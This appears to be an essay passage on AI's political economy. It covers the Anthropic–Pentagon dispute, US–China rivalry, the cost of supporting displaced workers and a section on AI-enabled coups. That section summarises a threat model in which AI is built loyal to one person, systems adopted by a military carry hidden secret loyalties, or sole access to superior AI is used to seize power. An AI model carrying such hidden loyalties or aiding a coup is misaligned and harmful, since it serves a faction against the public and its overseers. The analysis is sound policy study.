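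Four days before the signing, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

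The government and the companies can therefore cooperate on safety while fighting over who decides how the government uses AI. The fight matters more than the cooperation to citizens without work, because Anthropic objected to two uses that could make a government less dependent on the public.

Competition between companies could undermine such objections, because a rival can win the contract by offering the same service without conditions. If all six companies insisted on the same conditions, the government would have to accept those conditions, force the companies to give way or build its own AI. In this case the public might be safer if the companies cooperated instead of competing.

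Rivalry may help the public more when it extends to elections. In Ghosal and Proto's model, the weaker of two elites wants the majority as an ally. Anthropic, which is out of favor with the Pentagon, has supported a political network that favors the kind of safeguards many voters want. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, while the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. But Anthropic was calling for regulation well before its dispute with the Pentagon, so its support may come more from conviction than from a need for allies.

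### What the United States and China compete over

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that a country's power will depend less on its population and more on the capability of its AI and the number of chips it has to run it. A government that shares this view will pay more attention to a rival's chips than to its unemployment benefits. American policy is mostly consistent with this view. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Vance makes the same argument against heavy regulation. The public has different priorities. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 8 in 10 Americans wanted the government to protect workers, while slightly under half thought it highly important to compete with China.

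The two countries also compete for the approval of governments that want access to AI. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan to export American AI to allies. Three days later China proposed a world AI cooperation organization and promised to help poorer countries share in the technology. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". These statements concern the danger from AI itself and don't address the treatment of people who lose their work to it.

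During the Cold War, the Soviet Union embarrassed the United States by publicizing segregation. China has less to gain from publicizing how America treats displaced workers, because AI may displace Chinese workers too. That could change if one country gave its people a generous income from AI and advertised it to win admirers abroad.

### Seizing power with machines

Overthrowing a government has usually required the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the soldiers' and officials' jobs. They describe three ways in which a small group might gain control:

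- The head of a government or company could openly build AI systems that are loyal to one person.
- Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army or government later adopts.
- A few people could have sole access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

Rivalry within the elite might not help the public once its labor is no longer needed. Suppose two factions have 60 and 50 units of force, and the public can add 15 units to either. The weaker faction can win with the public's help, so it has a reason to offer people something. If machines multiply each faction's own force by ten, the factions have 600 and 500 units, and the public's 15 can no longer change the outcome. Neither faction then needs the public, even if the two are as hostile to each other as before.

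Votes keep their value as long as the losing faction accepts the result. If that faction can use machines to overturn an election, winning over the public is worth no more than those 15 units. Surveillance could then make the winner hard to remove. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose building some of the old restraints into AI systems. Developers could train the systems to refuse to help with a coup, outside experts could check them for secret loyalties, and several institutions could share access to the most capable ones. But governments may not want machines that can refuse. In the Anthropic case, the majority of the judges accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The government's concern is reasonable, since a company that can make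 a weapon refuse an illegal order could also make it refuse a legal one. This is also a reason not to let the company alone decide which orders a weapon refuses.

A coup of this kind would require much better machines than the robots used in Ukraine, which cannot yet replace most infantry. A ruler who already controlled the army and police would need less from the machines, perhaps only that they keep order if some officers refused to obey.

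### Would growth make support cheap?

Even an elite with nothing to fear might support idle citizens if doing so cost very little. Suppose supporting them takes 30% of a country's output today. If the economy grows tenfold and the support stays the same, it takes only 3%, and a mild dislike of seeing people go hungry might be enough to motivate the elite to provide it. Growing tenfold would take about 116 years at 2% a year, or about 24 years at 10%. Carvalho doubts that AI will necessarily bring such growth, partly because people who have to compete with it may stop investing in new skills.

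The 3% figure also assumes that people remain content with today's standard of living and that it costs no more to provide.

| What happens while output grows tenfold | Cost of support as a share of output |
|---|---|
| Support and its cost per person stay the same | 3% |
| Support triples | 9% |
| Support stays the same, but a third of it pays for housing, and rents rise tenfold | 12% |
| Support grows as fast as output | 30% |

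Western social spending rose as a share of output between 1960 and 1990, partly because voters expected more as their countries grew richer and could punish governments that did not provide it. Citizens who had lost their leverage might also expect more, but an only mildly generous elite could ignore those expectations and keep paying the 3%.

A government might not pay even that if it had other uses for the money. The United States spends roughly 3% of its output on its armed forces, so a saving of that size would matter to a government in an arms race. The owners of the machines might also prefer to spend the money on more machines.

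Foreign aid gives some idea of how much people will give to those who can neither vote for them nor threaten them. Rich donor countries gave about 0.3% of their national income in 2024, less than half of the 0.7% target the UN set in 1970, although they had become much richer since then. If elites were no more generous to idle citizens at home, 0.3% of an economy ten times larger would cover a tenth of the support in the example. The economy would have to be a hundred times larger for 0.3% to cover all of it.

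Idle citizens would probably do better than foreigners, because some of the people paying would be their relatives and former colleagues. They would also benefit if many people owned the machines. Owners who controlled a tenth of the larger economy could pay for all the support by giving up 30% of their output, even if every other owner refused. A single ruler who controlled all the machines might give nothing, and nobody else could afford to make up for it.

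Economic growth would give elites more to lose by sharing political power, because voters in an economy ten times larger could tax ten times as much. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, similarly argues that rising inequality would give elites more to lose from democracy while automation made workers less useful to them. Von Knebel thinks elites might still provide basic services to secure their own power, but considers this "far from guaranteed".
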